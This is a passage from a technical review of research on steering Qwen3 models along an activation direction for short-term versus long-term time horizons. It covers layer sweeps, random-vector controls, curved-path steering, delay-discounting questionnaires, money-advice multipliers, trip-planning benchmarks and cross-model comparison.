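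The percentages leave out answers that the program couldn't classify. Mráz and Shenk repeated the test with some randomness in the model's word choice and got similar long-term shares of 40.6% at −128, 74.3% without steering and 91.4% at +128. In that repeat, the program couldn't classify 2.4%, 6.6% and 12.2% of answers, respectively. Even if every unclassifiable answer were long-term without steering and short-term at +128, the long-term share would still rise from about 76% to about 80%. The fall at −128 is too large for unclassifiable answers to explain.

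| Layer | Explicit: choice gap (points) | Explicit: margin gap | Implicit: choice gap (points) | Implicit: margin gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23.9 | 0.158 | 4.6 | 0.112 |
| 28 | 25.3 | 0.125 | 10.2 | 0.121 |
| 32 | 37.6 | 0.175 | 11.0 | 0.101 |
| 36 | 37.5 | 0.183 | 14.6 | 0.084 |
| 40 | 28.0 | 0.399 | 10.0 | 0.146 |
| 44 | 59.4 | 0.813 | 36.5 | 0.263 |
| 48 | 25.7 | 0.824 | 14.6 | 0.268 |

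Each gap is the difference between the best result with a positive steering strength and the best result with a negative one, so it combines the effects of steering in both directions.

Layer 48 has about the same margin gap as layer 44 but less than half the choice gap. One possible reason is that the first few words of an answer usually determine the choice, while the margin averages over every word. Once the model has begun to copy an option from the prompt, the remaining words are easy to predict and carry little information about its preference. Mráz and Shenk chose layer 44 by its score on the same questions they used for their reported results, and they do not claim that the layer is special.

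At every layer, steering changes choices less on implicit questions than on explicit ones. This makes sense if part of the vector represents time words, since the implicit options contain none.

### What a random direction does

Adding any large vector might change some of a model's choices. As a control, Mráz and Shenk repeated the experiment with a random vector at each layer, perpendicular to d̂ and added at the same strengths. The share of long-term choices never moved by more than 5.6 points on explicit questions or 5.5 on implicit ones, and the sign of the strength did not consistently predict which way it moved.

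These figures measure change from the unsteered share, so the fair comparison at layer 44 is with the 43-point fall, not the 59.4-point gap. The difference is still large, which shows that the effect depends on the direction of steering as well as its strength.

The comparison with random vectors gives weaker support for steering on the implicit questions. The gap at layer 24 is 4.6 points, smaller than the shift a random vector produced with a single push. At layers 28, 32 and 40 the gaps are 10 to 11 points, and a random vector that moved the share by 5.5 points each way would produce a similar gap. The evidence that steering carries over to implicit questions therefore comes mostly from layer 44, with some support from layers 36 and 48.

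A random vector is also a weak control, because most directions in such a large space have no particular meaning. A direction from abstract to concrete writing would be a stronger one. The long-term options in the test are more abstract than the short-term ones, as in training, so a vector that only made the model prefer abstract answers would also raise the long-term share. A choice between the oak and the last-minute meeting from the earlier examples would show whether the vector steers the model toward long horizons or toward abstraction.

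### How large is a push of 128?

In these runs, the average length of the residual stream vector was 202 at layer 24 and 355 at layer 48. A push of 128 is therefore 63% of the average length at layer 24 and 36% at layer 48. Mráz and Shenk call a push of this size deliberately large. Pushes of up to 16 are less than 8% of the average length at either layer.

The push's size relative to the activation matters because each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before processing it. If the push is perpendicular to the original activation, it turns the activation by about 20 degrees at layer 48, and rescaling then leaves everything else in the activation about 6% weaker. At layer 24, it turns the activation by 32 degrees, and everything else is about 16% weaker after rescaling. Comparing these layers at equal strength therefore compares a larger disturbance at the earlier layer with a smaller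 one at the later layer.

### Steering the smaller model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with one vector from layer 26, where their probe was most accurate. They added it at every layer they tested and at all token positions, including those of the question. They built the vector from implicit answers but tested it on 20 held-out explicit questions, which makes it harder to attribute success to shared time words.

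Their score S is the margin defined above, averaged over the 20 questions. Without steering it is 0.17.

| Layer | Strength 20 | Strength 30 | Strength 40 | Strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
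| 25 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The best result is S = 1.39, at layer 22 with a strength of 50. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe this as about 3.4 times higher odds for the long-term answer. S is a difference between log probabilities, so exp(S) is a ratio of probabilities. Steering raises that ratio from exp(0.17) = 1.19 to exp(1.39) = 4.01, a factor of about 3.4.

S is an average per token, so a rise of 1.22 multiplies the odds for a typical token by about 3.4. If each answer were a single token and there were no other possibilities, this would raise the probability of the long-term answer from 54% to 80%. Real answers have several tokens, and for two answers of six tokens each, the same rise multiplies the ratio between their probabilities by 3.4⁶, or roughly 1,500. The 3.4 figure therefore doesn't measure how much more often the model would choose the long-term option, and it isn't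 comparable with the 76.8% and 93.1% from the larger model.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report forced-choice results only for positive steering strengths, so their evidence that the vector works in both directions comes from open-ended answers. They report no random-direction control for steering.

### Open-ended answers and the limit at 60

For that test, the model answered 13 neutral prompts in up to 90 tokens each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated every answer from −10 (clearly short-term) to +10 (clearly long-term).

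One prompt was about what a team should focus on when facing a major organisational challenge. Without steering, the model recommended clear communication and employee engagement, and its answer scored 2. At a steering strength of +50, it wrote about resilience and shared purpose, and the answer scored 6. At −50, it stressed immediate communication and knowing the deadline, and the answer scored −3.

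Steering at a strength of 50 moved the ratings by 2.4 points towards the long term and 4.0 towards the short term, averaged over layers 19 to 22. The larger shift towards the short term fits the idea that the unsteered model already leans towards the long term, as Qwen3-32B did. At layer 26, the same strength moved the ratings by 1.0 point towards the long term and 0.1 towards the short term.

The ratings are weak evidence that the model reasons over a different horizon. The judge was instructed to consider how often explicit time-related words appeared, so a vector that only added words like "future-ready" to otherwise identical advice would raise the score. No human ratings are available to check the judge against.

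In pilot runs at strengths of +60 and −60, the model's output became incoherent, so the researchers stopped at 50. They suggest that steering at those strengths went beyond the region where a straight line approximates the curve of time horizons.

A simpler calculation suggests that the push was very large. Before normalisation, the vector had a length of 30.3, which is the distance between the average short-term and average long-term answer at layer 26. A strength of 30 would therefore move an average short-term answer to about the long-term average. A strength of 50 goes 65% further, and 60 is about twice the distance. Activations there would be unusual even if the representation were straight. Adding a random vector of length 60 would help to decide between the explanations, because if that also made the output incoherent, a curved representation would not be needed to explain the incoherence.

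The forced-choice score does not reveal this breakdown. At layer 22, it rises almost linearly between strengths 10 and 50, by about 0.025 per unit. The score only compares two texts that the researchers wrote, so it can keep improving while the model loses the ability to write coherent text. Anyone choosing a strength should also look at generated answers.

### Why the best layer for reading is not the best for steering

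In Qwen3-4B, the probe was most accurate at layer 26, while steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this a probing–steering dissociation. They suggest that an intervention can redirect the computation in the middle layers, and that the upper layers represent its result more cleanly. This is plausible, but they do not test it directly, and there are several other possible explanations.

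The gap between the best layers for reading time horizon and the best layers for steering it may be smaller than it appears. The probe reads best at layer 26, but it beats layers 19 to 22 by only a handful of answers. Earlier layers, such as 10 or 15, might also steer better than those tested, since the sweep began at layer 19 and that layer ties for the best score at a strength of 20. In the table, steering becomes less effective after layer 22, even though time horizon remains easy to read.

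One reason could be that the residual stream usually grows through the network, so a fixed strength is a smaller proportion of it at later layers. In the table, layer 25 needs a strength of about 39 to match the score that layer 19 reaches with 20. For relative size to be the whole explanation, the stream would have to nearly double in length between those layers. Measuring its length, or setting each strength as a percentage of that length, would show whether this explanation is right.

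The vector may also need to be added before particular attention blocks, which can then carry its effect to other tokens. The scores do not fit well with layer 24 being such a block, even though its attention mattered most in the patching experiments. The largest drop comes between layers 22 and 23, before that block, and there is no comparable drop at layer 24 or just after it.

The vector came from layer 26 and should suit that layer best, so a mismatch between the vector and the layer cannot explain the gap, at least not in any simple way.

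The larger model makes any general rule doubtful, because its order is the reverse:

| Model | Layers where reading peaks | Layers where steering peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 26 (72% of the way up) | 19–22 (53–61%) |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 24–32 (38–50%) | 44–48 (69–75%) |

In Qwen3-32B, the later layers respond more even though the same push is proportionally smaller there, so relative size cannot explain the pattern. The studies also differ in which tokens they steer, whether each layer has its own vector, and which answers the vector comes from. Running each study's procedure on the other's model would show whether the model or the method determines which layers respond more. Until then, the only safe approach is to test steering at many layers rather than rely on a probe to choose one.

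### Comparisons nobody has made

The most practical missing test is a comparison with prompting, which Mráz and Shenk acknowledge they did not run. An instruction such as "Give most weight to consequences over the next 20 years" takes almost no effort to add and might change as many choices as steering at a strength of 128. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that prompting still outperforms steering on many benchmarks.

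Steering can show that the direction affects choices without outperforming a prompt, but as a way to control a deployed model it needs some advantage over prompting, such as finer adjustment or fewer side effects. A fair test would compare the quality of the answers when the prompt and the steering strength are set to produce the same share of long-term choices.

We also don't know whether the difference in means is the best vector to use. Mráz and Shenk trained three other probes but steered mainly with this direction. They say that comparing the directions at equal strength would show whether it is uniquely useful. Marks and Tegmark's results on truth give some reason to expect the difference in means to do well, but its advantage nearly vanished in their largest model. If several directions steered equally well, it would be harder to call any one of them the model's own representation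 of time horizon.

Neither study checks whether steering leaves unrelated abilities intact. A vector that changes time preference but also causes arithmetic mistakes would be a poor way to control the model, and its results would be hard to interpret because some changed choices might come from general confusion. Mráz and Shenk concede that knowing the size of the push does not rule this out. Researchers could test the models on arithmetic and factual questions at every steering strength and report the loss of accuracy beside the change in choices. For the smaller model, this would also show whether damage begins well before its output becomes visibly incoherent at a strength of 60.

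### Steering along a curve

If time horizons lie on a curve, researchers could move along the curve and not in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, describe a way to do it. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", it works as follows:

1. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gives one point per weekday.
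2. Compress these to 64 dimensions with PCA and fit a smooth curve s(u) through the points, where u is the position along the curve.
3. To steer from one day to another, change u in small steps and replace the model's activation with s(u) at each step.

With start h₀ and target h₁, at positions u₀ and u₁ on the curve, the two kinds of path are

straight: (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

curved: s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

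where t runs from 0 to 1. On the earlier half-circle of horizons, the straight path from a day to a century has its midpoint at the centre, 10 units from every point on the curve. The curved path has its midpoint at the year.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the curved path moved the model's answer through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without steering. On average across weekdays, months, letters and people's ages, they were 2.8 times as far away on the straight path as on the curved one. Ages are the closest match to time horizons because they form an open scale measured in years. For ages, the distance was 13.5 on the straight path and 5.2 on the curved path.

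Replacing the whole activation discards whatever else it contained about the prompt. *Spokes, not a Ring* uses a gentler version:

h → h + s(u) − c

where c is the average activation for the prompt's original day. This is still an addition, but the added vector depends on where the prompt starts. On the half-circle, moving from a month to a year means adding (7.1, 2.9), while moving from a decade to a century means adding (2.9, −7.1). No single steering vector can do both.

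Neither time-horizon study has tested steering along a curve. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list non-linear steering as future work, and Wurgaft and colleagues' language-model tasks do not include time horizon. The 16 deadlines would supply the points for a curve, and a good first test would be to steer a prompt along it from the 8-month point to the 10-year point and see where the model's choice changes. Steering the model's advice would be harder when the prompt mentions no deadline, because it is unclear where on the curve such a prompt begins.

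*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty with a method that needs only two groups of examples. It maps each activation into a space where curved structure becomes straighter, adds a vector there, and maps the result back. It then restores the part of the activation that the mapping lost. The method worked better than straight steering on several behaviours in two small models, most clearly where the activations were most curved. Researchers could apply it to the existing short-term and long-term pairs.

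Steering along a curve instead of a straight line would probably give more precise control over intermediate time horizons. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which a model's activations represent a bell-shaped distribution of numbers. Pushing the activations in a straight line towards an average of 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide by the time its average reached 500. Moving them along the curve kept the width about right. A straight push could cause the same problem for someone who wants a model to plan for five years, not simply for as long as possible.

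It is less clear that following a curve would fix the incoherence at 60. The straight push at 60 goes far beyond the average long-term answer, while a curved path between two known points ends at the second point. A straight push that stopped at the long-term average might also stay coherent, so a fair comparison would need to give both methods the same endpoints.

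## Whether the effect carries over to money and planning tasks

The steering tests described so far used questions much like those that produced the vectors. Choices between sums of money are a harder test because neither option is more strategic or abstract than the other. But a shift in these choices is hard to interpret without knowing how the models choose without steering, which depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

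### Patience on a questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. (This Qwen3-4B is the original model, not the Instruct-2507 version whose activations they studied.) *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) gives a typical item: $80 today or $85 in 157 days. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person is indifferent between the two when

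k = (later sum / sum today − 1) / delay in days

For this item k is 0.0004, so anyone with a higher k should take the $80. A respondent's score is the k consistent with the most answers.

The researchers told the models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. Qwen3-4B had a discount rate of 0.0025 and Qwen3-8B had 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people in a control group. At those rates, $100 due in a year is worth about $52 today for Qwen3-4B, $63 for Qwen3-8B and $17 for the control group, so the models look far more patient.

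A second method gave different results. For each item, the researchers kept today's sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the model switched from "now" to "later". They tested later sums up to 20 times today's sum. They repeated the search with chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers.

| | k from the questionnaire | Items where the search found a switch | Median k at the switch |
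|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, chain of thought | – | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, chain of thought | – | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | – | – |

By this method, Qwen3-4B is slightly less patient than people. A model could produce such conflicting results by considering the amounts and ignoring the delay. If it waited whenever it would get at least 50% more, its discount rate k would be 0.07 on a 7-day item and 0.003 on a 160-day item, and its overall score would depend on how the researchers combined these values.

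A missing switch is also ambiguous, because a model never switches if it always takes the money now or if it always waits. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing switch as extreme impatience, a refusal to wait for even 20 times today's sum. But in one condition Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. Its questionnaire score implies that it chose the later sum on most items, so many of its 19 missing switches probably occurred because it always chose to wait.

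Chain of thought made Qwen3-4B more impatient. It took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a discount rate (k) above 2.7, about 200 times the human figure. At a lower offer for the same item, its reasoning had cited possible inflation. Its reasoning also doesn't always match its answer. When the researchers told it to answer as a heroin user in treatment, its reasoning favored taking $14 today, but its answer was "later". With the same persona and chain of thought, Qwen3-8B chose to wait on 22 of the 27 items, and its reasoning mentioned supporting recovery. Real patients, however, discount the future about twice as steeply as the controls.

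*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated a GPT model's yearly discount rate at roughly 170 to 220%, depending on the language of the prompt. At 200%, a dollar due in a year is worth 33 cents today. That value shows less patience than the Qwen3 questionnaire scores imply, but it is still about twice the value implied by the human score.

A model may also recognise the questionnaire. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model that identified a similar set of questions as a classic test of discounting and attributed its answers to "a model of common human decision-making". Models often give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning, but because a model may recognise a published questionnaire, its answers are a poor measure of what it would advise in an ordinary conversation.

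### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 960 prompts to test choices like the one in the household example. Each prompt offers a choice between $20,000 in 6 months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in 10 years. The prompts vary the deadline, the order and labels of the options, and the framing. When the deadline is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so these are the prompts with a clear right answer.

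Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the late payout 47%, 50% and 53% of the time at these three deadlines. These rates are close to half because the model relied on option order, as mentioned earlier. When the options swapped places, it chose the same payout in only 6%, 0% and 6% of cases, where guessing would give about half. The size of the late payout made almost no difference.

The frontier models in the test, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the early payout 95 to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues discount the Claude models' success because these models seem to follow a simple cutoff, choosing the early payout for any deadline under ten years and the late payout at ten years. But that cutoff is correct when the late payout arrives after ten years. The test can't distinguish a fixed ten-year cutoff from correct reasoning because the payout dates never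 change. If the late payout came after four years instead, a model that reasoned about the deadline would move its cutoff to four years.

The original Qwen3-4B did worse than the Instruct version. It chose the late payout 55% of the time with a one-year deadline, 82% with two years and 92% with five. One would expect this pattern if a longer deadline simply made the longer-term option more appealing, whether or not it arrived in time.

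When the prompt gave no deadline, both versions nearly always took the late payout, even when it was only $100,000. Under hyperbolic discounting, that choice requires a discount rate k below about 0.0015. The original Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025 on the questionnaire, which predicts the opposite choice, because at that rate the early $20,000 is worth about $13,700 today and the late $100,000 about $9,900. A single discount rate therefore doesn't describe this model's choices on both tasks, even though both involve money and delay.

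Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that steering might recover the sensitivity to time that these choices lack, but adding the same vector to every prompt seems unlikely to do so. A strong enough push towards the short term would make the model take the $20,000 every time, regardless of the deadline, and still earn a perfect score at one to five years. A steered version of this test would need deadlines with different correct answers.

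### The indifference multiplier

Mráz and Shenk tested whether their vector, built from answers about plans and priorities, also changes advice about money. In each prompt, a user asks Qwen3-32B whether to take one sum now or another later. The prompts combine eight ratios of the delayed sum to the immediate one (1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 and 100), twelve delays from one hour to 3,650 days, and eight payment sizes, with the immediate sum between $30 and $800. This makes 768 prompts for each combination of layer and steering strength.

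They summarise the answers with an indifference multiplier, the ratio of delayed to immediate reward at which the model is equally inclined to take either. If the model always switched once from "now" to "later" as the ratio rose, the multiplier would simply be the switching point. Its answers sometimes go back and forth, so Mráz and Shenk average over the whole range of ratios. For each delay, the calculation works as follows:

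1. Put the ratios on a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.
2. Assign to each tested ratio the stretch of the scale that lies closest to it. Call its length w(i).
3. Find the fraction q(i) of answers at that ratio that choose "now", counting each "it depends" as half.
4. Compute the share of the scale on which the model chooses "now":

A = Σ w(i)·q(i) / Σ w(i)

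5. Convert this share back into a ratio. Because the scale runs from 1 to 100, the multiplier is

m = 100^A

If the model chooses "now" across half of the scale, then A = 0.5 and m = √100 = 10. The model would then be indifferent between an amount of money now and ten times that amount later.

On the actual grid, the model could come close to this by choosing "now" in every prompt with a ratio up to 5 and in two of the eight prompts with a ratio of 10. The ratios up to 5 cover 42.5% of the scale and the ratio of 10 covers 32.5%, so A = 0.425 + 0.25 × 0.325 = 0.506 and m = 10.3.

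The example also shows that the measure is coarse at the top of its scale. The ratios 10 and 100 together cover more than half the scale. A model that prefers $100 now to $1,000 later, but would wait for $10,000, gets a multiplier of 32 whether it would switch at $1,100 or $9,000.

### How far steering moved the advice

Mráz and Shenk show layer 40 in most detail. The multipliers here are geometric means over the twelve delays.

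| Steering strength | Indifference multiplier | Answers that choose "later" |
|---|---|---|
| −128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| 0 | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| +128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

An agent that discounted hyperbolically with the human k of 0.013 would get a multiplier of about 4.2 on this grid, and one with k = 0.0025 would get about 2.1. Without steering, Qwen3-32B's multiplier falls between these two values. With steering at +128, it is close to 1, the lowest possible value, so the test could hardly detect any further increase in patience.

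The effect is largest at long delays. Across the twelve delays, the multiplier at −128 is typically about 5 times the multiplier at +128, but at ten years it is more than 56 times as large. The 56-fold gap is a minimum because the grid ends at 100. At −128, every valid answer about a ten-year wait chose the immediate sum, even when the delayed sum was 100 times larger. That makes A equal to 1 and m equal to 100, but the model might also have refused 200 or 1,000 times as much.

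The results at the two extremes of steering are easier to judge as yearly returns. A gap of more than 56 means that the multiplier at +128 was below 1.8, which over ten years is a return of less than about 6% a year. At −128 the model turned down returns of about 58% a year. On ten-year offers, then, the model gave fairly ordinary financial advice when steered strongly towards the long term and terrible advice when steered strongly towards the short term.

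The result does not depend on layer 40. Mráz and Shenk repeated the test at all seven layers with some randomness in the model's word choice, which raised the unsteered multiplier to 3.22.

| Layer | Multiplier at −128 | Multiplier at +128 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.48 | 1.63 | 5.2 |
| 28 | 10.95 | 1.46 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 15.20 | 1.10 | 13.8 |
| 36 | 12.08 | 1.12 | 10.8 |
| 40 | 7.84 | 1.18 | 6.6 |
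| 44 | 10.08 | 2.36 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 15.11 | 2.09 | 7.2 |

Layer 44 had by far the largest effect on choices between short-term and long-term plans, but it has the smallest effect here. If the vector only raised or lowered one general time preference, the same layers should work best on both tasks. The two tasks may depend on different parts of what the vector contains.

Random vectors of the same length also moved the multiplier, but not in a consistent direction. The ratio between the multipliers at −128 and +128 ranged from 0.39 to 1.69 across layers. A ratio of 0.39 is a 2.6-fold change in the wrong direction, so adding any large vector causes some movement. In the matching runs, the time-horizon vector's ratios ranged from 4.55 to 14.46, always in the expected direction.

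This is the best evidence so far that the vector contains more than a writing style, and Mráz and Shenk also call it their strongest evidence of generalisation.

A simpler possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to recommend whatever comes later, without weighing delay against reward. The effect is concentrated at long delays, but this seems to be only weak evidence against that explanation, because a fixed push towards "now" would also change few answers about a one-hour wait, where the larger sum is an easy choice, and many about a ten-year wait, where the model is less certain.

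The present grid stops at equal sums. Adding offers in which the later sum is smaller would help test whether positive steering makes the model favour lateness itself. Even a very patient person should not prefer $80 in a year to $100 now, so if the steered model recommended the $80, it would be favouring the later option because it is later.

*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, provides another check. In one version of its money questions, the prompt gives an annual interest rate that the model must apply. If a steered model still applied a stated rate of 5%, steering would have changed only its default advice, not its ability to compare the offers. If it did not apply the rate, steering would have damaged its ability to calculate or follow instructions, and the change in multiplier would be weaker evidence of a change in time preference.

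### Planning a trip

Mráz and Shenk also tested whether steering affects how well the model plans. They used 180 queries from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model must write a day-by-day itinerary with transport, accommodation, meals and attractions. The queries cover three levels of difficulty and three trip lengths. They again steered at layer 40, which they chose to save computing time, not because it suited the task.

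Most of TravelPlanner's metrics were of little use for this model. Without steering, the model delivered a plan for 96.7% of queries, which left almost no room for improvement. It almost never satisfied all the constraints on a trip, so the strictest metrics were near zero and could hardly fall. Mráz and Shenk therefore chose the share of individual commonsense checks that the plans passed. If each plan passed seven of eight checks, this share would be 87.5%, while the share of plans that passed every check would be zero.

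Moderate steering towards the long term raised the share of checks passed, and steering towards the short term lowered it. At a strength of +128, the share also fell, which the researchers attribute to the text starting to lose coherence. This problem did not appear at the same strength and layer in the money test, which required the model to produce only a few words.

The gain is weak evidence that the vector improves planning. Mráz and Shenk don't know which checks changed from fail to pass, and they describe no random-vector control for this task. A model could pass more checks by writing more carefully or filling in the format more completely, without thinking further ahead. About 6 of the 180 queries produced no plan. If the metric counts their checks as failures, delivering those plans could also raise the score by as much as three percentage points.

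The task also matches the concept poorly, because a trip lasts days and the benchmark doesn't ask the model to give up anything now for a later benefit. A good itinerary requires tracking a budget and making the parts fit together, which an impatient planner could do as well as a patient one. To test whether steering helps the model keep a plan consistent across days, one could compare its effect on checks that link several days, such as whether the total cost stays within budget, with its effect on checks of a single meal or hotel.

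### Is the effect specific to time?

Money promised for ten years from now is less certain than money in hand, so a vector that made Qwen3-32B more cautious would raise its indifference multiplier even if it didn't change the model's time preference. Mood could matter too, since psychologists have found that sad people are less willing to wait for a larger reward.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, directly steered the attitude to risk of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked the model to choose between pairs of gambles 3,000 times. Each time they kept the gamble it chose and replaced the other, so the gambles they kept gradually came to reflect its preferences. They then fitted a regression that predicted these preferences from the model's activations, and used the regression weights as a steering vector. Adding the vector made the model more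 willing to take gambles such as an 80% chance of $4,000 over a guaranteed $3,000, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the vector changed how risky the model rated real-world events and what it wrote about risk. None of these three kinds of test included delayed rewards, so the study does not show whether a vector for risk also changes patience.

How the vector was built is also relevant to time horizons. A vector derived from contrasting words about risk and safety had little effect on the model's gambles, while vectors derived from the model's own evaluations of gambles worked well. Both time-horizon studies used vectors built from contrasting texts. Researchers could instead predict Qwen3-32B's answers to the money questions from its activations, and check whether the resulting vector resembles the one built from short-term and long-term answers.

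Emotion studies come closer to a direct test. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced emotions in Qwen3-4B in two ways, by describing a feeling in the prompt and by adding an emotion vector to the activations. Their tasks included choices between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one. They modelled the probability of waiting as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁·d + b₂·r)

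where d is the extra delay, r is how much larger the later payment is in relative terms, and σ is the same function as in logistic regression.

Tak and colleagues found that, without steering, Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer delays. This is the reverse of normal discounting, where b₁ is negative when b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger payment to keep the probability the same. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, though it discounted little over short delays. The Qwen3-4B result fits the suspicion from the Kirby questionnaire that the model doesn't weigh delay sensibly. It also makes an emotional effect hard to interpret, because "more impatient" has no clear meaning for a model that prefers longer waits.

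Tak and colleagues plot the emotions' effects on these choices alongside those for their other tasks, but for the delayed-payment test they mainly discuss the unsteered model. They describe the effects on gambling more fully. A prompt describing fear made the model refuse almost every gamble, whatever the odds. The fear vector shifted its choices more gradually, and the model still gambled more when the odds improved. If the same held for time, an instruction to think long-term might change more choices than steering does, but leave the model less responsive to how much it would gain by waiting.

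Testing both vectors on both tasks in one model would settle much of this. If a time-horizon vector moved choices about delayed payments by 40 percentage points and choices about immediate gambles by 5, and a risk vector did the opposite, the time-horizon vector would be fairly specific. If the time-horizon vector moved both kinds of choice by 40 points, it would more likely control something they share, such as willingness to give up a sure gain for a larger, less certain one. Mráz and Shenk did not test their vector on gambles, so their money results fit either outcome.

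## Whether the direction holds across models, prompts and conversations

All the time-horizon steering described so far used two models from the same family. We can't generalise from them without knowing whether other models have such a direction and whether it lies at a similar relative depth. We also need to know whether, within one model, a vector fitted on one kind of prompt still works when the instructions change or the conversation grows long. Even if every model had a usable direction about two-thirds of the way through its layers, a few lines of new instructions might make it useless in all of them.

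### Comparing directions between models

Cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, is a poor way to compare directions from different models. Often it can't be computed because the vectors have different numbers of entries, such as 2,560 in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama 2-7B. Even if the sizes matched, the result would mean little because each model's coordinates are largely arbitrary.

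Suppose someone takes a trained model and rotates every activation by a matrix R. They also adjust the weights so that each component undoes the rotation when it reads from the residual stream and reapplies it when it writes. The new model gives exactly the same answers as the old one. A probe with weights w becomes Rw, and its readings stay the same:

(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

The direction has moved, however. In two dimensions, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0, even though the two models are the same in every way that matters. There is also no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to share coordinates.

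Rotating a model's activations and its direction together leaves the scores along that direction unchanged, so researchers could compare scores across models. They would run the same 500 answers through both models, score each answer along each model's own time-horizon direction, and correlate the two sets of scores. They should do this separately for the short-term and long-term answers, because any two decent probes will score the long-term group higher, and that difference alone would produce a correlation. A high correlation within each group would mean that the models share more than the distinction between short-term and long-term answers.

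Researchers could also fit a linear map A from one model's activations to the other's, using ordinary text unrelated to time. They could then steer the second model with A·d, where d is the first model's direction. If this worked nearly as well as steering with the second model's own vector, the two models would very probably represent the contrast between short and long time horizons in corresponding ways. The existing time-horizon studies allow only cruder comparisons of how steering changes behaviour and up to which layer it works.

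### The two Qwen3 studies side by side

Even those comparisons are difficult because almost every part of the procedure changed along with the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied the smaller model in this table, and Mráz and Shenk studied the larger one.

| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 billion | 32 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 64 |
| Examples behind the steering vector | 300 implicit pairs | 400 explicit pairs |
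| Activation taken from each answer | Last token | Average over all tokens |
| Layer the vector comes from | 26 (0.72 of depth) | Each steered layer has its own vector |
| Layers steered | 19–26 (0.53–0.72) | 24–48 (0.38–0.75) |
| Tokens steered | All | Last prompt token and every generated token |
| Strengths | Up to 50 | Up to 128 |

Both studies found that steering along the direction can shift answers toward either the short term or the long term. This agreement is more convincing because the procedures differed, so a mistake in one, such as a bad choice of token, is unlikely to produce the same result in the other. But the different procedures also make it hard to interpret disagreements, such as which layers respond most to steering. The steering strengths can't be compared directly either, because a strength of 50 may be large relative to one model's residual stream and small relative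 to the other's.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose the smaller model partly because its preferences stay stable when the prompt changes slightly, while those of similarly sized models drift. That makes sense for a detailed study, but a direction is probably easier to find in a model that answers consistently. They leave other models to future work, and Mráz and Shenk studied only Qwen3 models, so neither study tests whether a model from another developer has a time-horizon direction.

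### Patching in nine Qwen3 models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues did repeat one experiment at other sizes. They patched activations between investment prompts in nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including the original Qwen3-4B and the Instruct-2507 version. They used the same bank of prompts for every model. (Their main run on the Instruct version used 71 pairs.) Their measure is

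recovery = (y(patched) − y(corrupted)) / (y(clean) − y(corrupted))

where y is the difference between the model's scores for the two options. The "clean" prompt supplies the saved activation and the "corrupted" prompt receives it. A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the answer to the clean prompt.

Patching the whole residual stream at the last token before the choice raised recovery above 0.5 at 65% to 70% of the model's depth and to 1 by 80% in all nine models. The attention blocks had their largest effect at 60% to 70% of depth. The effect of the feed-forward blocks never exceeded 0.4 and had no clear peak. The models' curves lined up when plotted against relative depth but not against layer number.

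In a model with 36 layers, 0.6 to 0.7 of depth means layers 22 to 25, which include the attention block at layer 24 that stood out in the earlier searches. Qwen3-32B was not among the nine models, but its range would be layers 39 to 44, which includes the layer where steering changed the most choices between plans, layer 44. The match at layer 44 is weak confirmation, because two of the seven layers that Mráz and Shenk tested are in the range, and their largest effect on the money questions came at layer 32, halfway through the model.

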